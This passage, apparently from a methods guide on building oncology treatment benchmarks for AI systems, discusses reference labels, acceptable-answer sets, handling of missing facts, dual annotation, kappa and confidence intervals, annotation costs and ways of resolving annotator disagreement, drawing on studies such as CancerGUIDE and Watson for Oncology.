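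Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so the label for a published case often records a treatment that departs from standard advice. The second figure therefore does not show that the models knew little about bowel cancer guidelines. The model GLM-5 ranked third on the guideline items but ninth on the published cases when the researchers compared drugs by class. The two sets also differ in their cases and tasks, so the choice of label explains only part of such changes in rank.

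The best label depends on the purpose of the test. A guideline path suits a test of whether a system follows the guideline. Unell and colleagues had oncologists label 121 lung cancer cases with guideline paths. A board decision suits a system that helps prepare board meetings, and the treatment given suits a system that predicts what doctors will do. A test builder who has more than one of these labels can store them separately and report a score for each.

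### One correct answer or an acceptable set

A label can contain one answer or an acceptable set, meaning every answer the evaluation counts as correct. Watson for Oncology shows how much this choice can change a score. IBM developed the system with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and hospitals in several countries tried it in the late 2010s. For each patient, it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

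*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies that reported where the clinical team's choice fell in Watson's output.

| Watson's category for the team's treatment | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not available | 110 | 6.3% |

If only "recommended" treatments count, Watson's output matched the teams' decisions in 55.2% of the 1,738 cases. If treatments "for consideration" also count, agreement rises to 84.1% for the same outputs and decisions. Oehring and colleagues used the broader rule for the Watson studies, which made up 23 of the 31 in their review.

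In these studies, the AI system supplied the set of acceptable treatments and the clinicians gave a single answer, so a system could raise its agreement rate by listing more treatments. A benchmark can avoid this problem if clinicians write the acceptable set and the system must give one answer.

Liu and colleagues compared Watson's output with the treatment given to 149 Chinese lung cancer patients. Agreement was 42.3% when they counted only Watson's "recommended" treatments and 65.8% when they also counted those "for consideration". They calculated that it would have reached about 93% if Watson had also offered two local alternatives. One was to give chemotherapy and radiation in sequence rather than together, which they said Chinese patients often tolerate better. The other was to use two drugs developed in China, icotinib and Endostar.

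Both alternatives may be reasonable. But Liu and colleagues worked at the hospital that had given these treatments, and they proposed the additions after seeing the mismatches. Almost any system will score well if the evaluator keeps adding acceptable answers until the mismatches disappear, so evaluators should finalize the set of acceptable answers before they see the system's. Liu and colleagues also left out 33 patients whose cases Watson could not process. Counting those cases as failures would have lowered agreement from 65.8% to 54%.

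Partial credit also allows for more than one answer, but it can hide serious faults. In *Lung Cancer Assistant*, Sesen, Peake and colleagues (2014) tested a British prototype on 4,020 patients from a national database, using the recorded treatment as the label. They counted a partial match when the system's recommendation included the recorded treatment or overlapped with it, so "surgery followed by chemotherapy" partially matched "surgery".

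One version of the prototype applied rules from published guidelines. It matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, and at least partially in 79%. A second version chose the treatment with the highest predicted chance of surviving one year. It matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases, and at least partially in 76%.

The second version recommended surgery, alone or with other treatments, for almost everyone and never recommended radiation alone or chemotherapy alone. Partial credit almost hid this fault by shrinking the gap between the two versions from 30 percentage points to three. For a patient, adding chemotherapy to surgery can mean months of extra treatment.

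An acceptable set can be more precise because it lists each alternative. For the invented patient, it could contain the four approved combinations of immunotherapy and chemotherapy before surgery, as well as surgery followed by drug treatment. It would exclude a targeted drug for a mutation she does not have. Annotators may still disagree about what belongs in the set. Some evaluators instead weight each answer by the share of experts who chose it.

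Krollmann and colleagues reported major and minor differences separately. Major differences concerned the main strategy, such as whether to give chemotherapy, and minor ones concerned details such as the type of drug or the length of treatment. ChatGPT matched the guideline's main strategy in 25 of 30 cases, and in 21 of those it also matched the details. Reporting both figures shows that four of the nine mismatches concerned only details.

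### What to do when facts are missing

Annotators will handle gaps in a record, such as the missing EGFR result, in different ways unless the instructions tell them whether to assume a value, choose a treatment that is reasonable whatever the missing value is, or say that the record is insufficient.

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well oncologists agree on when information is sufficient. They wrote 500 fictitious lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug treatment and one of four reference labels.

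- **Supported:** the treatment suits the tumour, and the case contains the necessary facts.
- **Partially supported:** the treatment suits the tumour, but something about the patient, such as poor fitness, requires an oncologist's review.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence does not justify the treatment for this tumour.
- **Insufficient information:** a critical fact is missing.

Two oncologists who treat lung cancer independently labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the reference labels. Oncologist A matched the reference labels in all 50 cases, and Oncologist B matched them in 34 (kappa 0.553).

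| Reference label | Cases | Matched by oncologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 20 | 19 |
| Partially supported | 10 | 8 |
| Supported | 10 | 6 |
| Insufficient information | 10 | 1 |

Nine of the 16 disagreements were in cases with the reference label "insufficient information". Ashrafi and colleagues attribute seven directly to missing facts. Oncologist A followed the written definition, which required the patient's performance status and previous treatment, while oncologist B accepted the genetic evidence as enough. Three more were about whether crizotinib, a drug for tumours with an altered ROS1 gene, had to be the best option to count as "supported" or only an approved one. Another two concerned patients with poor performance status.

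The researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed, so the 68% match rate does not estimate how often oncologists disagree in general. Oncologist A's perfect score shows that a specialist can apply the definitions as the builders intended, but not that the definitions are right. Oncologist B may have been following ordinary practice, in which a doctor can judge that a drug suits a tumour before knowing everything about the patient.

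The builder can prevent much of this disagreement by listing the facts that each decision requires. The required facts differ between decisions. Ashrafi and colleagues' auditing program classifies disease stage, performance status, previous treatment and confirmation of the biomarker as critical, but PD-L1 only as useful background. For drug treatment before lung surgery, however, Owen included PD-L1 among the minimum tests.

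The answer format also needs to let annotators record that a fact is missing. An annotator could name the test the patient needs, or write a conditional label, such as immunotherapy and chemotherapy before surgery if there is no EGFR mutation, and surgery followed by a targeted drug if there is one. To test treatment choice alone, the builder can add the missing result to the case instead.

In the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, the correct response to about 84% of the guideline items is to ask for more information before acting. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed too early on about 21% of guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. A benchmark that accepted only named treatments could not have detected this difference.

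### Working out an answer or checking one

Annotators can work out an answer from the record or check someone else's. Checking is faster. Zhang and colleagues estimated that it took their reviewers about two minutes per item, or roughly 67 hours for one oncologist to check the entire benchmark.

In their study, a rule-based program marked the AI models' answers as correct, partial or incorrect. Two oncologists then reviewed a sample of 225 items, including 25 that both saw. They agreed on 22 of those 25 (88%), with a kappa of 0.757. In all three disagreements, the program had marked the answer "partial", and one oncologist accepted this while the other thought the answer was fully correct.

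This result supports the program's marking, but it is a poor guide to how often two oncologists would choose the same guideline path unaided. For each item, the reviewers saw the patient's details, the guideline answer, the AI model's answer and the program's verdict. They were told to judge the verdict and not to reassess the guideline answer, so they didn't have to do the hardest part of annotation, which is finding the right answer in the guideline.

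Asking clinicians to check a proposed answer can also hide real differences of judgement. If an evaluator proposes nivolumab and chemotherapy for the invented patient, two oncologists may both accept it. Working alone, one might have written nivolumab and the other pembrolizumab. Their agreement is useful for building a set of acceptable answers, but it does not show that both would have chosen the proposed one.

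An unaided annotator also has more opportunities to diverge. If two annotators independently had an 88% chance of agreeing at each of four nodes, they would follow the same path through all four in only 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 60%, of cases. This is only an illustration, because real nodes are not independent and some are much easier than others. The 88% is also uncertain, because a sample of 25 items is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 96%.

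The oncologists in *OpenMTB-Audit* also checked proposed treatments, yet they agreed on only 68% of cases. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, they had no reference answer to consult and had to decide for themselves whether the information was sufficient. The studies also used different cases and categories, but the contrast suggests that a shared reference answer may account for much of the high agreement in Zhang and colleagues' study.

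Checking is still a sensible way to find faulty labels. Zhang and colleagues asked two other oncologists to assess 80 reference answers from items that no model had answered correctly. The oncologists saw no AI output, and both judged the reference answer wrong in only two cases. A builder with a limited budget could ask annotators to trace a sample of paths unaided and check the remaining labels. The annotators should not see answers from the AI system being tested, because they might adopt its choices and raise its score.

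### How far clearer questions help

Some disagreement will remain even after the builder has settled these choices. The largest analysis of the problem, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), uses data from HealthBench, a test of how well AI chatbots answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then decided whether the reply met a stated criterion. The analysis covers 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

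Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variation in the yes-or-no judgements among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physicians were therefore similar in their overall strictness. The criterion mattered more, because chatbots met some criteria more often than others. Most of the variation was specific to the case, including how a particular physician responded to a particular reply. This variation also included physicians' own inconsistency, which could not be measured separately because no physician had judged the same case twice.

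A separate group of physicians had classified the uncertainty in the health question for 8,526 of the cases. They called it reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous wording, and irreducible if it came from medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

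The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none. Irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. Similarly, under a separate classification, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of those with enough.

However, the three categories explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, and they disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty. The category is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will disagree on a particular case. If clearer questions reduced disagreement in the first group to 13.2%, disagreement across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. This would be a worthwhile improvement, but about two-thirds of the disagreement would remain, and the estimate assumes that missing information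 caused the entire difference between the two groups.

The finding on irreducible uncertainty may not apply to cancer treatment. HealthBench's physicians judged a chatbot's replies, and two doctors can agree that a reply explains an uncertain choice well even if they would choose differently. In the German bowel cancer survey and the Hungarian breast cancer study, specialists chose treatments themselves and disagreed most where the guideline left the decision open.

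Extra information may also help more in oncology when the missing fact determines which branch of the guideline applies, as the genomic test score often does for breast cancer. A builder can look for such facts in a small pilot by asking annotators what else they needed to know. The builder can then add that information to the cases and have different annotators label them again.

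## Annotating cases twice and measuring agreement

Careful instructions reduce disagreement but do not remove it, so evaluators use dual annotation, in which a second annotator independently labels some of the cases. CancerGUIDE, a lung cancer benchmark, is a good example because Unell and colleagues published their instructions, their costs and the cause of every conflict.

### CancerGUIDE's records and instructions

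The benchmark contains the records of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. The average record has 54,755 characters, or roughly 9,000 words of notes, test results and medical history. Twelve board-certified oncologists and one fellow, a doctor completing specialist training, wrote the labels. They had 13 years of clinical experience on average.

Unell and colleagues banned annotators from using AI tools and enforced the ban with time-tracking software and screenshot checks. Otherwise annotators could have copied a chatbot's answers, and the benchmark would then have favoured systems similar to that chatbot.

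Reading a case took 46.5 minutes on average, and a board-certified clinician cost $500 an hour, so one reading cost about $388. Labelling all 121 cases once cost about $46,900.

The annotators traced each patient through a tree of 3,302 nodes, which OpenAI's o3 model had extracted from the NCCN guideline. Software checked the tree's format, but no clinical expert verified its content. The annotators also had the full guideline for reference, but if the tree contained a mistake, two annotators could still both follow it and agree on a wrong path.

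The instructions set out four tasks:

- Trace the steps the patient had gone through, and record every node without skipping any.
- End at a terminal node. If the patient's care had not yet reached one, continue along the path the guideline recommends.
- Tick a box if the care complied with the guideline, and give a reason if it did not.
- Note any case to which the lung cancer guideline does not apply.

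These tasks combine two kinds of label, the treatment given and the guideline path. If the patient's doctors followed the guideline, one path served as both labels. Otherwise, the annotator had to record the path the doctors took and mark it as non-compliant. Unell and colleagues treated non-compliance as a valid answer to test whether AI systems detect departures from the guideline.

The instructions also told annotators that they "do not need to speculate beyond what is described", but did not forbid them from speculating about missing facts.

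### Eleven cases with two readings

Eleven of the 121 cases had two independent readings.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The clinicians agreed | 7 |
| They disagreed about whether the patient's care complied with the guideline | 2 |
| They made different assumptions about the patient's history | 1 |
| One clinician made a staging error | 1 |

As the researchers describe them, none of the four conflicts was about which treatment would be better for the patient. The staging error was a slip that the clinician corrected in discussion. The conflict over the patient's history was reducible, because both clinicians agreed once the researchers told them to rely strictly on the record. The two disputes about compliance may have come from the double task, although they could also involve judgement. For example, two oncologists might disagree about whether a patient's surgical risk was high enough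 to justify radiation therapy instead.

The labels may also have hidden some disagreement, because two oncologists who prefer different drug regimens record the same terminal node if it lists both.

Unell and colleagues excluded the two compliance disputes from the benchmark and reported agreement on seven of the remaining nine cases (78%), which they describe as a realistic upper bound for AI systems. But seven of 11 (64%) better describes how reliable the labels are, because the annotators had to judge compliance in every case and only the second reading exposed the two disputes. If the other 110 cases are similar, a second reading would expose compliance disputes in about 20 of them, but nobody knows which ones. With only 11 cases read twice, the true number could be anywhere from about six to 52.

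An evaluator should calculate agreement from the annotators' first answers, before any discussion. In CancerGUIDE, discussion resolved at least two of the four conflicts, so agreement calculated afterwards would have been at least nine of 11. *Thomson* (2026) recommends the same order for expert annotation in any field: testing the instructions, having the experts work independently, and only then reconciling selected cases.

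First answers can still be less independent than they appear. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of step-by-step medical reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.691 between two physicians' initial answers, before any corrections. But the physicians were reviewing errors that a computer system had already marked. Any marks a physician accepted counted as that physician's own answer, which can inflate agreement.

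Both annotators also need the same instructions. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from hospital admission records, two clinicians marked every documented diagnosis that fitted the patient. They chose exactly the same diagnoses in 89% of the cases they both annotated. A third clinician marked only the most likely diagnosis and matched the first clinician exactly in 82 of 121 cases (68%). In 15 of the 39 mismatches, the third clinician had chosen part of the first clinician's longer list. The researchers left the third clinician out of their agreement figure because the mismatches reflected the different instructions as well as differences between the clinicians.

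### Treatment match and path overlap

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer. CancerGUIDE's treatment match is raw agreement on the final treatment. For the 11 cases it is 7/11, or 0.636.

Raw agreement counts every mismatch equally, whether or not it would matter to a patient. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) examined what its mismatches consisted of. Two of four oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma. The oncologists agreed directly on 65.2% of the questions, close to CancerGUIDE's 63.6%.

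A senior blood specialist then classified the disagreements. Of the 143 that led to an agreed reference answer, 56 were between interchangeable answers, 52 were clinically insignificant and only 12 were clinically significant. Counting the 56 as matches would raise agreement from 65% to 76%. Many of the questions were about facts in the record rather than the choice of treatment, so the share of harmless disagreements may differ in CancerGUIDE.

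Path overlap compares the whole routes two annotators take through the guideline. It is the number of nodes their paths share, divided by the number of distinct nodes across the two paths combined. If each annotator records five nodes and four are the same, the paths contain six distinct nodes, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Identical paths score 1, and paths with no node in common score 0.

The average overlap for CancerGUIDE's 11 cases was 0.692. If the seven agreeing pairs recorded identical paths, the other four pairs averaged only about 0.15. Two five-node paths score 0.11 if they share only their first node and 0.25 if they share only their first two. The clinicians who disagreed therefore probably diverged near the start of the guideline, where staging takes place.

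Path overlap has three weaknesses:

- **It does not show which node differs.** One wrong node out of five gives 0.67 whether the error is a harmless detail of staging or the treatment itself.
- **It lowers the score for stopping early.** If one annotator stops at the third of five nodes because a test result is missing, the overlap is 3/5, although the two paths never contradict each other.
- **It depends on how the builder drew the tree.** If the builder copies shared pages into every branch that reaches them, two annotators who split after the first node share no later nodes, even if they read the same pages and chose the same drug.

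Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) raise a related objection in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. Two clinicians can reach the same decision by different valid paths, so comparing paths with a single reference lowers the scores of others that also follow the guideline. An evaluator should therefore report both treatment match and path overlap.

Unell and colleagues used both measures to score AI models against the clinicians' labels.

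| Model | Treatment match | Path overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.364 | 0.483 |
| o3 | 0.364 | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.355 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.339 | 0.455 |
| o4-mini | 0.339 | 0.433 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.298 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.112 | 0.174 |

The best treatment match, 0.364, corresponds to 44 of 121 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.45, which includes the score of every other model except Llama. The order of the top seven models is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

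These models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Results for newer models come from benchmarks with different rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, scored highest of nine models on Zhang and colleagues' NCCN items, at 0.372. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The best model chose the right next step for 71.9% of patients from a set of alternative plans, which is easier than finding a path through thousands of nodes.

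### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

All kappa measures use the same formula to subtract chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two annotators, correcting for the agreement expected by chance given how often each annotator gives each answer. Suppose two oncologists each decide whether the same 100 patients should have surgery.

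| | Oncologist B: surgery | Oncologist B: no surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist A: surgery | 85 | 5 |
| Oncologist A: no surgery | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 patients. Each recommends surgery 90% of the time, so by chance both would say "surgery" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would say "no surgery" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

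**Fleiss' kappa** works for more than two annotators and pools their answers to find how common each answer is. Different people can label different cases, which suits a project like CancerGUIDE, where 13 clinicians shared the labeling.

**Free-marginal kappa** assumes that a guessing annotator would choose every category equally often. Hoeijmakers and colleagues used Randolph's version, which works for any number of annotators, to measure agreement among the eleven Dutch tumour boards. They sorted the treatments into four categories, so chance agreement was 25%. The boards agreed on 57.3% of treatment comparisons, which gives a kappa of (0.573 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.43.

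The 57.3% is the share of pairs of boards that agreed on a patient, averaged over all ten patients. For patient 5, five boards chose surgery first and six chose treatment before surgery. Eleven boards form 55 pairs, of which 10 agreed on surgery first and 15 agreed on treatment before surgery, so agreement was 25/55, or 45%.

Free-marginal kappa depends heavily on the number of categories. The same 57.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.15 with two categories and 0.53 with ten. A researcher could therefore raise kappa by adding categories that nobody uses. Hoeijmakers and colleagues merged similar categories to avoid overstating agreement in this way.

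Correcting for chance agreement matters little in CancerGUIDE because the labels contain 48 treatments. If all 48 were equally likely, chance agreement would be about 2%, and a treatment match of 0.636 would become a kappa of 0.63. Some treatments are more common than others, so the real correction would be somewhat larger.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses when the answers have a natural order. Zhang and colleagues used it for the verdicts "incorrect", "partial" and "correct", so a disagreement between neighbouring verdicts counted half as much as one between "incorrect" and "correct". All three disagreements between their oncologists were between neighbouring verdicts, so the reported kappa of 0.757 is higher than an unweighted kappa would be.

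Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, can be used when cases have different numbers of ratings. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses it for 50 cases about ethical values in medicine, of which 43 had two further ratings from physicians and seven had three. The physicians judged whether each possible decision promoted or violated a value such as the patient's autonomy. They agreed 59.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.527.

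### When one answer dominates

The two oncologists in the surgery example agreed on 90% of patients, but their kappa was 0.44. If each had recommended surgery for only half the patients, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore result from cases that were too similar to test the annotators, rather than from careless annotation.

The Dutch boards show how large this effect can be. They also judged whether each patient's cancer had spread to distant organs, and they answered no 105 times out of 110. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa as well.

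| Question to the boards | Raw agreement | Free-marginal kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type of treatment? | 57.3% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Has the cancer spread to distant organs? | 91.8% | 0.88 | 0.07 |

For the question about spread, agreement looks excellent by one kappa and almost absent by the other, although both describe the same answers. Even for treatment, the rating depends on the measure. Hoeijmakers and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor and values from 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good, so their own figure of 0.43 is intermediate, while a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 would be poor.

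The measures give similar results when the answers are balanced. For the breast cancer recommendations that Licata and colleagues collected before the test result, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.47, and Fleiss' kappa and the free-marginal formula both give 0.46.

When one answer dominates, it is better to report agreement separately for each answer. For each diagnosis, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, takes the cases in which at least one of two psychiatrists gave it and reports how often both did. The result was 92.4% for moderate recurrent depression but 62.8% for unspecified dementia, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

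The same calculation explains the Dutch result. When at least one board in a pair said that the cancer had not spread, both said so 92% of the time. When at least one said that it had spread, both said so in only one of 29 pairs. Because the boards rarely reported spread, an evaluator who saw only the 91.8% figure would think these labels reliable, even though the boards almost never agreed on the finding that would change a patient's treatment most.

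### The margin of error

CancerGUIDE's agreement figure comes from 11 cases. If one more pair of clinicians had agreed, it would have been 73% instead of 64%.

A common formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed agreement and n is the number of cases. It works well for large samples. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) applies it to 3,864 comparisons between an AI judge and human annotators, with 95.37% agreement, and finds a margin of error of 0.66 percentage points. The formula can fail badly for small samples. For CancerGUIDE's agreement of seven out of nine, it gives an interval from 0.51 to 1.05, even though agreement cannot exceed 1.

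The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Its formula, with z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For seven of 11, this gives 0.60 ± 0.25, so the clinicians' true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.85. For the seven of nine left after the exclusions, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.94. The two intervals overlap so much that the rise in observed agreement from 64% to 78% is no evidence that the remaining labels are more reliable.

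The builder can rearrange the simpler formula to find how many cases a planned study needs. For an expected agreement near 0.636 and a margin of ±0.10, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.636 × 0.364 / 0.10², or about 89 cases. At CancerGUIDE's rates, 89 second readings would cost about $34,500.

| Cases read twice | 95% interval if about 64% agree | Cost of the second readings |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.35 to 0.85 | $4,300 |
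| 30 | 0.46 to 0.78 | $11,600 |
| 89 | 0.54 to 0.73 | $34,500 |
| 121 | 0.55 to 0.72 | $46,900 |

The first few dozen second readings narrow the interval most, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Reaching a margin of 0.05 would take about 356 cases, nearly three times as many as the whole benchmark contains.

These figures leave out the time needed to resolve conflicts. At the average rate, CancerGUIDE's 132 readings took about 102 hours, but Unell and colleagues report more than 130 hours of specialist work in total. They do not break down the difference, but some of it may have been spent in meetings about disputed cases.

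A builder with $34,500 could instead label 89 new cases once. With 210 cases, the margin on the best model's score would shrink from about 0.09 to 0.07. But this margin only covers how the score might vary with different patients. It doesn't include the chance that another oncologist would have labeled the cases differently, which 11 double readings can estimate only roughly. For CancerGUIDE, the second readings would probably have been a better use of the money.

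The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Moll and colleagues asked five questions about each patient, and a confusing record could cause disagreement on several of them. Their 500 questions therefore contain less information than 500 questions that were each about a different patient would.

Measured agreement also depends on which annotators are chosen. Licata and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair among their 16 oncologists, and before the test result it ranged from −0.14 to 0.93. Some of that range is noise, since each pair shared only 30 patients. Even so, a builder who hired just two of these oncologists could have found almost perfect agreement or none beyond chance. CancerGUIDE's 13 clinicians could form 78 pairs, and its 11 double readings can cover at most 11 of them. Spreading the second readings across many pairs makes the result depend less on any one pair.

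### Which cases to read twice

To estimate agreement across the whole benchmark, the builder should choose the cases at random. Unell and colleagues do not say how they chose their 11. Their 64% agreement is probably too low an estimate for the other 110 cases if they picked difficult records, and probably too high if they picked short, simple ones. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error.

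A random sample can miss rare types of case, so the builder can also sample separately from each type. Zhang and colleagues chose 25 items for both oncologists to review, keeping the same mix of question types as in their larger sample. In six of the 25, the right answer was to ask for missing information. That is too few to measure agreement on this type of question, but it ensures that the overall measure of agreement includes it.

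If the purpose is to find and repair bad labels, choosing cases at random for a second annotation wastes money on easy ones. It helps the builder to know in advance which cases annotators are likely to disagree on.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed that a computer can partly predict when doctors will disagree. The study used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. The study measured disagreement as the chance that two of a photograph's grades, drawn at random with replacement, would differ. For grades of 2, 2 and 3, this is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or 0.44.

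They compared two ways of predicting disagreement. The first was to train a model to predict the grades and then calculate how widely its predictions were spread. The second was to train a model to predict the disagreement directly. They proved that the first method is biased when the doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor gives one patient grade 2 and the other grade 3. A model given only the photographs will predict an even split between the grades, which looks like strong disagreement even though the doctors agreed about each patient.

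The direct method was also slightly better in practice. Given one photograph with high disagreement and one with low disagreement, the best direct model ranked them correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best indirect one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a separate set of photographs, the researchers ranked cases by how far individual doctors' grades lay from a consensus reached by three doctors. The best direct model matched this ranking about as well as a ranking calculated from five doctors' grades did.

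This method needs a large collection of cases that several doctors have already graded, and a builder with 121 lung cancer records has no such collection. The photographs are also much simpler than a 9,000-word record. The study shows that disagreement is partly predictable, but its models would not help choose oncology cases.

Disagreement between AI models is a cheaper way to find hard cases than having clinicians annotate cases twice. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most, and explained their reasons. An AI model used these explanations to revise the labelling instructions. AI models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the revised instructions, compared with 57.8% with instructions that two experts had refined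 over six months. Tutoring is very different from oncology, but the result suggests that studying hard cases is an efficient way to find gaps in instructions.

Cases chosen this way, like most of those that Ashrafi and colleagues had read twice, give a misleading estimate of overall agreement. A builder can avoid this by recording how each case was chosen and weighting the results. Suppose 30 of 121 cases look hard. The builder has all 30 read twice, along with 30 of the other 91 chosen at random, and the annotators agree on 40% of the hard cases and 75% of the others. Pooling the 60 cases gives 57.5% agreement. Weighting each group by its size in the benchmark gives (30 × 0.40 + 91 × 0.75) / 121, or about 66%.

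Choosing cases for a second reading by disagreement between AI models also misses some bad labels. If an annotator and every model overlook an EGFR mutation deep in the record, the models will agree with one another and the case will not be selected. Only the random sample can catch such errors, so the builder should not drop it to make room for more hard cases.

### Sending cases back to the same reader

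Dual annotation cannot separate differences of view between annotators from each annotator's own inconsistency, so the builder must also have annotators relabel some of their own cases.

Raghu and colleagues cite a tuberculosis handbook reporting that radiologists disagreed with each other 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Each radiologist's own inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement between them.

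CancerGUIDE reports only agreement between clinicians, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from individual clinicians judging the same case differently on different occasions. The staging error might not have recurred if the same clinician had reread the record a month later, while a dispute about compliance might have recurred at every reading.

Annotators should receive the repeat cases several weeks after the first reading, mixed with new ones, without being told which are repeats. Some will still recognise an unusual patient, which makes them look more consistent than they are. At CancerGUIDE's rates, 20 repeat readings would cost about $7,750. If the annotators repeated their own answer in 16 of the 20, the 95% interval would run from 58% to 92%, which is too wide for a precise estimate but enough to reveal a serious problem.

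If annotators often change their own answers when they label a case again, clearer instructions about how to search the record may help, as may more readings of each case. If they repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, another reading by the same people will add little, and the builder has to decide what to do with two stable but conflicting labels.

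## Turning conflicting answers into one label

A simple accuracy score needs one label for each case, so a builder whose annotators disagree has to combine their answers or choose between them. The builder can count votes, ask a third reader to decide, have the annotators discuss the case until they agree, or convene a formal panel. Each method discards information, so the original answers are worth keeping. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises publishing them with the final labels.

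### Majority vote

In a majority vote, each case receives the label that the most annotators chose. If there is a tie, the builder can drop the case or ask one more annotator. Stricter versions require more than half of the votes, or all of them.

Three readings of all 121 CancerGUIDE cases would cost about $140,700 at that benchmark's rates. A third vote cannot overturn two matching ones, so the builder can pay for a third reading only where the first two conflict. If four in 11 cases conflict, as in CancerGUIDE's double readings, the total would fall to about $110,800.

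Voting suits questions with few possible answers. Three oncologists choosing among 48 treatments may give three different answers. The builder could instead vote on each node of the guideline path, but this can produce a path that most annotators rejected.

| | Can she safely have surgery? | EGFR mutation? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | Immunotherapy and chemotherapy, then surgery |
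| Annotator 2 | Yes | Yes | Surgery, then a targeted drug |
| Annotator 3 | No | No | Radiation therapy |
| Majority | Yes | No | No winner |

Voting separately at the two nodes leads to immunotherapy and chemotherapy before surgery, a path that only annotator 1 chose. The votes may have corrected a mistake, if annotator 2 misread the pathology report, but they may also have overruled a sound judgement by annotator 3 that surgery was too dangerous. The vote count cannot show which happened, so it is safer to vote on the whole path and have someone reread the record when no path wins.

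A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. The Dutch boards split six to five over patient 5, but the label would be the same if all 11 had agreed.

### Choosing whose votes count

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested whether leaving inconsistent annotators out of a vote improves the result. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure.

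The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. They then measured how well each model predicted its consultant's ratings of records it had not been trained on, and called this "learnability". Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score suggests that the consultant applied rules inconsistently, or that the rules were too complex for a model to learn from 60 examples.

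Next, the researchers trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and another on the majority vote of only those who scored above 0.7. They tested both models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, for whom the correct answer was A, and half from patients who died within the hour, for whom it was E. The model trained on the full vote scored 0.254, and the model trained on the selective vote scored 0.438.

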